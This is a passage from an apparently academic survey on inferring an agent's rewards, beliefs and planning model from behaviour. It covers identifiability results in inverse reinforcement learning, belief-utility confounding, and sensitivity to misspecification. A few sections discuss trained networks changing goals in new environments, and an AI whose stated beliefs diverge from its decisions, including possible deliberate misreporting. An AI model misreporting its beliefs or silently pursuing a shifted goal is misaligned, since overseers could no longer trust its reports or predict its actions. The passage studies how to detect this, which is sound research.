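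These theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but they don't show that transfer usually fails. The worst cases need huge rewards that happen to offset each other. If the analyst knows that every reward is between -10 and 10, then raising the slip rate from 10% to 11% can shift the average in the floor example by only about 0.11.

Another way to narrow down the possible rewards is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, so that the robot gets the same reward for being in the workshop whichever command took it there. Cao and colleagues show when a single noisy policy then determines the reward up to a constant. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same place. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the condition is that a chain of links connects every pair of states. This fails in a world that alternates between day and night at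 each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time one leaves the policy unchanged.

Like other restrictions on the utility function, requiring the reward to depend only on the state makes the fixed-utility assumption testable, even within a single environment. With 10 states and 5 actions, 10 reward values have to account for 40 independent action probabilities, and most policies fit no such reward.

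### Watching the agent in several environments

When several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, watching it in others may narrow them down. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that more experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. If the agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state, no experiment can reveal the reward's scale or a constant added to it in every state. Amin and Singh regard these as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is zero everywhere.

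Experimenters can remove the remaining ambiguity by changing the agent's environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, a little less. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y has value too, and the distances show roughly how much.

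An experimenter who can create any transition function needs surprisingly few environments:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to its partner, so its choice shows which state is better. Keep the winners and repeat until one state remains, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

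Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 20 environments.

Few experimenters have such control, so Amin and Singh also tried a 10-by-10 grid in which they could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts had an error above 5. They did much better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to a series of tasks, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

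Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two noisy agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant, if both agents maximise causal entropy and their transition functions or discount factors differ in the right way. Different discount factors help because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads, and a less patient agent gives the future less weight. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted rewards to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95. These reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. Adding a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, cut the errors in the rewards by a factor of about ten.

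Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition on the two environments into one that an analyst can check before observing any behaviour:

$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

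There are 2|S| unknowns, one value per state in each environment, and 1 is subtracted because no behaviour reveals the constant. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments tested met the condition. On a 100-square grid, raising the chance of a random move from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to meet it.

But no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. An agent might love sunshine, but this won't affect its choices unless it gains some influence over the weather. For the same reason, the missing information often does no harm. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with changing winds. Observing the agent under four wind patterns narrowed the candidate rewards as far as any number could. The recovered reward was still wrong, yet an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new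 wind pattern. They also prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer in this way exactly when watching the original agent in the new environment would not narrow the candidates further.

In practice the environments also need to differ enough. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour there. These sets are flat, like lines or planes, and the angles between them measure how much they differ. The smallest angle is always zero, because both sets include adding a constant to the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from two agents transfers better to new environments when the second-smallest angle is larger. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that diverse environments allow broad transfer,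 while very similar ones guarantee only local transfer.

### The same utility in every environment

All of these methods assume that the reward stays the same across environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent in changing surroundings instead of several agents, but they still require its reward to stay fixed. An experimenter can easily put copies of a trained network into as many environments as the method needs, but the network may pursue different goals in different environments, which would violate this assumption. The environments that best separate the candidate rewards are those that differ most from one another. Some of these will probably be unlike anything in training, and the network's goal is most likely to change there.

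The method can sometimes show that two policies don't share a reward. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, either one reward fits both policies, up to a constant, or none does. With 10 states and 5 actions, two policies supply 80 independent probabilities, but a shared reward has only 50 numbers, so most pairs of policies have no shared reward. A fitting program will still return the closest fit it finds, so the analyst has to check how good that fit is. A bad fit may mean that the policies don't share a reward or that the assumed behavioural model is wrong.

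A good fit in a few environments is weak evidence for a fixed utility function when we observe only one choice in each. Suppose the corridor robot always takes the best action, and an experimenter moves the workshop further away while leaving the kitchen one step to the left. The robot goes right when the workshop is two or three steps away and left when it is four steps away. One utility function explains this if the kitchen is worth between 73% and 81% of the workshop, because the discount is 73% for four steps and 81% for three. But a robot whose utility function rewards only the workshop in short corridors and only the kitchen in long ones would make the same three choices.

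The experimenter can separate the two explanations by moving the kitchen one step further away and leaving the workshop four steps away. The kitchen is then worth at most 73% of the workshop's reward (0.9 × 81%), and the workshop is also worth 73% of that reward from four steps away. Barring an exact tie, the robot with one utility function turns right again, while the robot with two goals still goes left.

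## How unknown beliefs add to the ambiguity

A robot with one utility function could also fail the last test in the corridor. If it wrongly believes the workshop is five steps away instead of four, it may go left, as the robot with two goals does. The results so far on recovering rewards assume that the analyst knows what the agent believes about its environment. Without that knowledge, the analyst may mistake the old goal combined with an unexpected belief for a new goal.

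### Why beliefs and utilities trade off

Suppose someone would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet and thinks the chance of rain is 0.2. An umbrella saves them 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, so they carry one whenever the nuisance of carrying it is less than 2 units. Someone who would lose only 5 units but puts the chance of rain at 0.4 also saves 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, so they make the same choices. An observer can infer the product of probability and loss from these choices, but not either number alone. The two people's choices can differ only if their beliefs change. If both accept a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, the umbrella saves the first person 5 units on average and the second 2.5.

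The same problem arises in Savage's theorem, whose derivation of probabilities from preferences assumes that a prize has the same utility whichever state of the world it arrives in. If utility can depend on the state, take an agent with probabilities P(s) and utility u(s, x) for prize x in state s, and choose any other probabilities Q(s) that are above zero wherever P(s) is. For a bet that pays x_s in state s,

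$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right].$$

An agent with beliefs Q and the utility in brackets therefore ranks every bet the same way the first agent does. In the rain example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the loss.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A woman believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if they could enjoy it together. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she weighs a dollar paid on his recovery against a dollar paid otherwise as 0.1 × 3 to 0.9 × 1, or 1 to 3. An observer who assumes a dollar is always worth the same to her would conclude that she puts his chances at 25%. Savage called the problem serious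 but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists consider the ambiguity harmless because both descriptions predict the same bets. Tsakas answers that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. An investor may ask what a property expert expects of house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Anyone studying an agent's goals has a similar reason to want to know its beliefs. New evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions if they agree on how likely it is in each state, because Bayes' rule then changes P(s) and Q(s) in the same proportions and both descriptions still predict the same bets. But if the agent adopts a stated probability, like the one in the rain forecast, the two descriptions can predict different bets.

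### Inferring both from choices over time

Economists face this problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers people's preferences from their decisions over time. The field developed separately from IRL, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the field's standard model gives the same choice probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities.

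With 10 states and 5 actions, a policy has 40 independent numbers, too few to determine the 50 rewards. An analyst who doesn't know what the agent believes about transitions also has to find 450 transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy then uses the agent's believed transition function, so each possible belief gives its own set of rewards.

Assuming the wrong beliefs for an agent can distort the preferences inferred from its behavior. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study that found that Burger King acted on biased beliefs, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition too small. The same risk exists in IRL, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) addresses it by jointly estimating the agent's rewards, its beliefs about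 the dynamics, and the real dynamics.

It is easier to infer a person's beliefs or rewards when the other is known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. If researchers assume this reward and restrict the form the beliefs can take, they can infer from where the players serve how they think each serve affects their chances. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies this idea to IRL. Its method estimates a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

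*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) proves that an analyst can sometimes recover both an agent's utilities and its beliefs from choices alone. The simplest case is when the data include the agent's last decision. Beliefs about the future don't affect that decision, so the analyst can infer utilities from it and then infer beliefs from earlier decisions.

Suppose many similar women decide each year whether to work, and their household income is either low or high. They are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

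1. In the final year, 50% of the women with low incomes work and 93% of those with high incomes do. If not working has a utility of 0 at either income, these choices imply that the final year is worth about 2 more to a woman with a high income.
2. One year earlier, 71% of the women with low incomes work. The log-odds of working are about 0.9, up from 0 in the final year. The immediate utilities are the same in both years, so the increase must come from what the women expect working to do to next year's income.
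3. If they believe that working raises the chance of a high income by Δ, then 0.9 × 2 × Δ = 0.9, so Δ is 0.5.

The answer depends on the assumption in the first step. If we add 1 unit to the utility of both working and not working at the high income, the final-year choices stay the same, but the gap between the two incomes grows from 2 to 3. The same data then imply that Δ is 0.33, so the trade-off between beliefs and utilities remains because the choice of a zero point affects the inferred Δ.

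An and colleagues also need to know the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the agent's beliefs about one action in one state. With J states, their general method needs 2J − 2 periods of data if the data include the final decision, or 2J periods if they don't. If the task is endless and stable, so that choices don't change over time, the method needs full knowledge of the agent's beliefs about one action, and an additional variable that affects utility linearly and whose changes the agent predicts correctly.

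An and colleagues applied their method to American survey data and found that women with low household incomes were too optimistic about their incomes rising. They estimated that with accurate beliefs, women with low and medium incomes would work more and those with high incomes would work less.

For learned agents, the method's main limitation is that it assumes utilities and beliefs don't change, so it cannot establish that an agent has a fixed utility function. Data from additional periods might show that the assumptions can't all be true, but wouldn't show which one is false.

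### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict about an agent whose utility is known but whose beliefs are not. They represent those beliefs as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of other variables and hidden factors. The agent makes the decision d that maximises the expected value of its utility Y under this internal world model, where Y lies between 0 and 1. The model need not describe how the agent computes its choices.

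Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is *grounded* in the environment where the observer watched it. This means that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions there:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d,$$

where V stands for all the variables, including utility, P̂ is the agent's prediction and P is what really happens. The observer is assumed to know these probabilities for every decision.

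The environment then changes. In the simplest kind of shift, written do(z), something outside the agent's control fixes a variable Z at the value z. Grounding doesn't say what the agent believes will happen next, because the agent may never have seen anyone fix Z. Its *preference gap* between decisions d and d\* in context c is

$$\Delta_{d>d^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[Y \mid do(z,d),c] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[Y \mid do(z,d^*),c].$$

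An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any world model consistent with the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two conditions are equivalent.

The main theorem uses three numbers that the observer can work out for each decision d. Let q_d be the probability that context c occurs together with Z = z, let m_d be the average utility in those cases, and let r_d be the probability that Z has some other value. A grounded agent is weakly predictable after the shift do(z) if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d\*,

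$$\frac{q_d\,m_d}{q_d+r_d} \;>\; \frac{q_{d^*}\,m_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility the agent could assign to d, given the observations, and the second is the highest it could assign to d\*. The observer can rule out d\* when the worst case for d is better than the best case for d\*. If no pair passes this test, then any decision is worse than the alternatives under some world models that fit the observations, but not under others.

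### Two world models, opposite treatments

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1 and also affects recovery. Hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first under normal conditions and then, according to two possible world models, if a second drug fixes Z at 1.

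| Patient type | Normal Z | Works normally | Works with Z fixed at 1, first model | Works with Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

Normally A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Both world models predict exactly these results, along with the normal blood pressures. With Z fixed at 1, the first model predicts that A works for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so B is still better. The second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B, so an AI with that model would switch to A.

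The two models can differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. For types 1 and 4 it changes nothing, and the observations settle what happens. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the fractions in the theorem simplify, and the lowest possible preference gaps are

$$\min \Delta_{B>A} = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{A>B} = 0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8.$$

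In the first calculation, B works for types 1 and 4 (0.4) and is assumed to fail for everyone else. A works for type 4 (0.2) and is assumed to work for the other three types (0.6). Both gaps can be negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observations help a little, since without them either gap could be as low as −1.

### What makes a shift predictable

A shift is easier to predict when it sets variables to values that were already common. In the medical example, B beats A by 50 percentage points among patients whose blood pressure was already 1. If that gap stayed the same but these patients made up more than two-thirds of the total, B's worst case would beat A's best case. If they made up 80%, for instance, B would work for at least 80% of all patients and A for at most 60%.

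Watching an agent grounded in several environments also narrows the range, and so does knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. But if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data they have. Learning the new distribution of blood pressure may help, but it doesn't always rule out a treatment. For example, if the share of patients with Z = 1 rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons, Bellot and colleagues' lower bounds for those patients are −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B, so both treatments remain possible.

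Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, the lower bounds in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might also have learned to pursue its own notion of recovery instead of the measured one. If at least 90% of measured recoveries are also recoveries under its notion, for each treatment at each blood pressure, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two notions, both bounds are −1. So an observer who knows neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about a new situation must assume some link between the utility and something measurable to predict anything from the agent's past behaviour.

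### When changed behaviour is evidence of a changed goal

A medical AI with the second world model would switch to A when patients start taking the second drug, even if its goal were still to cure as many patients as possible. Changed behaviour alone therefore doesn't refute the fixed-utility assumption. Similarly, some game-playing agents that seem to pursue another goal in new levels might still have the old goal but a mistaken belief about how to reach it.

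The theorem also shows when a switch would be informative. If 80% of the observed patients already had Z at 1, no grounded agent that maximises recovery would switch to A. An AI that switched must have a different goal, have been wrong about the effects of its treatments, or have failed to choose the best one.

Otherwise the observer needs other data. The observer could show the AI how patients on the second drug respond to each treatment, and see whether it goes back to the treatment that works better. An AI that switched because of a mistaken belief should do so, if it can learn from what it sees. The demonstration should not involve further training on the reward, because that could change the AI's goal as well as its beliefs. The observer could also give the AI a choice whose results are obvious, like An and colleagues' final period. For example, the corridor robot could be put one step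 from both rooms, where its beliefs about distance no longer matter.

Tsakas proposes measuring beliefs through bets on something the agent has no stake in. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Say she would put the chance that he took the placebo at 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 50%, so her overall probability of recovery is 20%. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10%, which is what she believed before she heard about the drug. The analyst can then infer her utilities from ordinary bets. The method requires her to update her beliefs correctly, or in a way that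 the analyst can measure and correct for.

An experimenter can ask a language model for its beliefs, but the answers may not be the beliefs behind its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test this without assuming any particular utility function. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the condition, the model's decision should give no further information about whether the patient has it. The decision should also shift steadily towards diagnosis, or whichever option is better for patients who have the condition, as the reported probability rises.

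Yamin and colleagues tested Llama-4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, all released in 2025, on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions contained information that the reported probabilities left out, though usually not much. Using the decisions as well reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Decisions clearly shifted in the expected way in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

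Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have made the same decisions. It would not rule out deliberate misreporting. So if the medical AI prescribes A while reporting that B is more likely to work, its goal may have changed, or its report may not match the belief it acted on. A changed goal becomes more likely if the AI's reports have matched its decisions in similar cases, and if it still prescribes A after seeing B work better.

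## What happens when the model of the agent's choices is wrong

A medical AI that keeps prescribing treatment A after seeing B work better may want something other than recoveries, or it may want recoveries and choose badly. To tell which, an observer needs a model of how the AI makes choices, and the results so far assume that this model is correct. An observer who has to infer the model along with the reward function can't rule out any reward function.

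### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a pair (p, R). The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Whatever deterministic policy the agent follows, these three pairs fit it:

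- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner ignores the reward and follows π, and the reward is zero everywhere.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy fits that behaviour equally well with every reward function. If the corridor robot always goes right, it may be competent and prefer the workshop, it may prefer the kitchen but always pick the worse option, or it may turn right whatever is there.

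Watching the robot in more environments helps only a little. A reward for doing what π does has the same weakness as the log-policy reward, because it predicts that a robot with crossed motor wires will go on choosing "right". But an observer can always reverse both halves of a pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

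$$-p(-R) = p(R),$$

and this holds in every environment. A competent robot that likes the workshop and a perfectly incompetent one that hates it will behave identically wherever the experimenter puts them.

If two planner-reward pairs always predict the same behaviour, the difference between them matters only to someone who wants to combine the reward with another planner. An assistant that tries to get people what they want does this, and so does anyone forecasting what an agent would do if it became better at planning. A more competent robot would keep heading for the workshop under one pair but switch to the kitchen under the other. This forecast matters in practice because developers often make networks more capable. An assistant that knows nothing about R also has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the assistant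 follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Their argument has three steps:

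1. Any pair that fits produces the policy in one short operation, which is to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The three pairs above need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the highest reward. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it also determines how far each of the agent's decisions falls short of what the agent wants.

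The first two steps assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character, but it would not be a natural choice.

The evidence for the third step is informal. In one anchoring experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of people's preferences would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and a study in which hearing an argument changed some participants' minds about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles.

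One objection is that the same reasoning would show that simplicity is no guide in physics, which few people believe. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, combined with empty initial conditions, also fits that history. On this view, the mistake is in the third step. The reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since the policy already contains the effects of every bias. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy, which would make them slightly longer.

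This is possible, but it would require a short way to derive a full account of the agent's mistakes from the policy, and nobody has found one. Simplicity also gives almost no reason to prefer a competent agent that wants R to the reversed pair, an incompetent agent that wants the opposite, because a program that finds the lowest reward is as long as one that finds the highest.

For a network that learned a game in a simulator, the shortest program that generates its policy may be the training code. That code contains a reward function, but its "planner" is the whole training process. A preference for simple explanations could then select the training reward even if the network learned a different goal.

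Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward, which observation can't supply. People seem to share many of these. Most of us, for example, would assume that someone who swears after missing a bus wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few such assumptions, observers could infer the rest from data. For a trained network, a natural assumption is that it is good at achieving its goals in the situations it trained on. Its training scores can't confirm this, because a network that aimed to lose and always failed would score as well as one that aimed to win and succeeded.

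### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without the formal argument. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considers it wide open.

Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, gives no guidance on how to model human error. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything the person does, including the mistakes. To act better than the person, a machine needs a description of those mistakes so it can discard them. Simple descriptions work in narrow domains such as driving across town, where people are close to rational. Christiano doubts they would work for designing a city, and he expects a full account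 of human error to be as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. He also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer.

For a trained network, this easy problem is close to the real one, because an experimenter can run the network on any input as many times as needed, which nobody can do with a person. If Christiano is right, this access makes it easier to predict the network's choices but still doesn't show which of them are mistakes.

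### Ordinary mistakes about an agent

Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can go wrong in more everyday ways. If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available to an agent, the agent will seem to dislike that action. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about the available options were sometimes catastrophic. An observer may also misjudge what the agent knows, so that someone who walks to a closed café seems to have wanted a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting a password seems to enjoy resetting it.

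Procrastination shows how a wrong behavioural model can give a confident wrong answer. Many people appear to discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value quickly over the first few days and slowly after that. Suppose Alice divides every cost or benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A tedious paper costs her 1 on the day she writes it and brings a benefit of 20 ten days later. Writing it today is worth

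$$-1 + \frac{20}{11} \approx 0.82, \qquad \text{and tomorrow} \qquad -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{20}{12} \approx 1.17.$$

So she waits, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the last possible day she writes the paper, because 0.82 is better than nothing. An agent with an ordinary discount factor would never wait like this, since delaying a worthwhile task only reduces its value.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an agent, Alice, who has nine days to finish a task and works on the last. Their IRL model assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort it would take. When she finally worked, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned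 a high probability to her not caring about the task.

A model that predicts choices accurately can still make such errors. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error in its account of the plan could bring it below 99%, and an observer who compares accuracy would then choose the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans accept that details of how the person works might favour the correct model, but they note that simple models have sometimes predicted better than ones closer to the underlying mechanism. For example, models that use only the preceding words have predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees.

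The same problem arises for a network that takes hundreds of small steps towards a result. Held-out accuracy averaged over all the steps mostly measures how well a model predicts the routine ones. A better test would give extra weight to the few steps where the candidate goals would lead to different choices.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which mistakes about how the agent chooses are harmless. They suppose that an observer with unlimited data fits a reward function using the wrong behavioural model. The inferred reward might still have the same best policies as the true one, or it might meet a stricter standard and rank all policies correctly.

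| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong α, and others that have no simple description | a wrong α |

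The optimal model is fragile because it treats every mistake as a deliberate choice. In the hundred-choice example, it implied that an agent with an 88 to 12 split was indifferent. Boltzmann rationality does much better because it allows almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the agent chooses the best action most often. Alice doesn't meet even this condition, because she usually waits on days when working would serve her better.

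Recovering the full ranking is harder because it requires β to be the same in every state. Suppose an agent faces two unrelated choices. In the first, the better option is worth 1 more and the agent chooses carefully, with β at 4. In the second, the better option is worth 2 more and β is only 1. An observer who assumes that β is 1 in both infers gaps of 4 and 2. The observer identifies both better options correctly but wrongly concludes that the agent would lose more by choosing wrongly in the first. A network trained more on one task than another might choose this way.

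Some departures from rationality make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move doesn't show which one is. An optimistic agent risks the hole for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the agent is optimistic, or the move might look like a liking for danger.

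### When the model is almost right

A nearly correct discount factor or transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), although they had presumed otherwise when they published the earlier results. They measured errors on the same scale as before, from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for reversed ones. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 is about as bad as guessing.

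They first considered small changes to the observed policy, which could come from a slightly wrong model or too little data. With β at 1, an agent that values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75%. The two policies are almost identical, but their reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1. It would take about 150,000 choices to tell the first agent from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence level.

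Skalse and Abate prove that considering only reward functions with reasonably large numbers doesn't solve the problem. It fails because of potential shaping, where adding large potentials makes the numbers as big as we like without strengthening the agent's preference. Requiring a minimum gap between the two options would avoid this example. If the gap is at least 1, the agent picks its preferred option at least 73% of the time.

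For the discount factor, suppose an agent can go from A to a goal directly, for no reward, or through B. It discounts by 0.9 per step, and its choices show that going through B is worth 1 more. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 might infer a reward of 179 for reaching B and −200 for the last step:

$$179 - 0.89 \times 200 = 1, \qquad 179 - 0.9 \times 200 = -1.$$

The inferred reward fits perfectly under the observer's assumed discount factor, but it ranks the two routes in the wrong order under the agent's real one. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two discount factors differ at all, no error bound below 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three standard models in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

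They prove the same for the transition function, and one of their examples needs no large rewards. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around, so it never hits a wall. The grid is slippery, so pressing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The agent gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Pressing "right" earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so the agent presses it often. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery concludes that the agent likes moving straight right, even though that move gives it a reward of −1.

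These are worst cases, and ordinary errors can be much smaller. In the corridor, if the robot always takes the best action and goes right, the workshop must be worth at least 1.11 times as much as the kitchen. An observer who uses a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would put the minimum at 1.12. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions in advance can remove the counterexamples. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Improving a behavioural model is therefore worthwhile, even though a nearly accurate model doesn't guarantee a nearly accurate reward.

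An experimenter can look up the discount factor in a network's training code, but the network's choices may reflect a different discount factor or none.

### Learning the agent's biases from data

An observer might learn the behavioural model instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tested this with simulated people with systematic biases. A neural network represented the planner, taking an environment and a reward function and producing a policy. The researchers fitted the network and the unknown rewards together to the simulated behaviour.

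Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this should fail without further assumptions, and it did. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah says that the planner and reward jointly reproduced the behaviour, but that optimising the learned reward earned about zero on average, as a random reward would have done. The researchers therefore tried two extra assumptions:

- They knew the true rewards in some of the tasks. They used those tasks to learn the planner, froze it, and then inferred the rewards in the remaining tasks.
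- They knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the planner to imitate optimal behaviour and then let it adjust to the person's choices.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is only an approximate planner, and switching to it from an exact planning algorithm lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They recommend a middle ground between learning the biases flexibly and relying on what psychologists already know about them.

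Both versions also assume that the person plans the same way in every task. Shah points out that this is hard to state precisely, because a planner that follows different rules in different environments is technically still a single planner. The assumption is therefore meaningful only if the planner has to be simple. The fixed-utility assumption has the same weakness and a similar remedy. An observer who lets both the planner and the reward vary freely between tasks can explain any behaviour.

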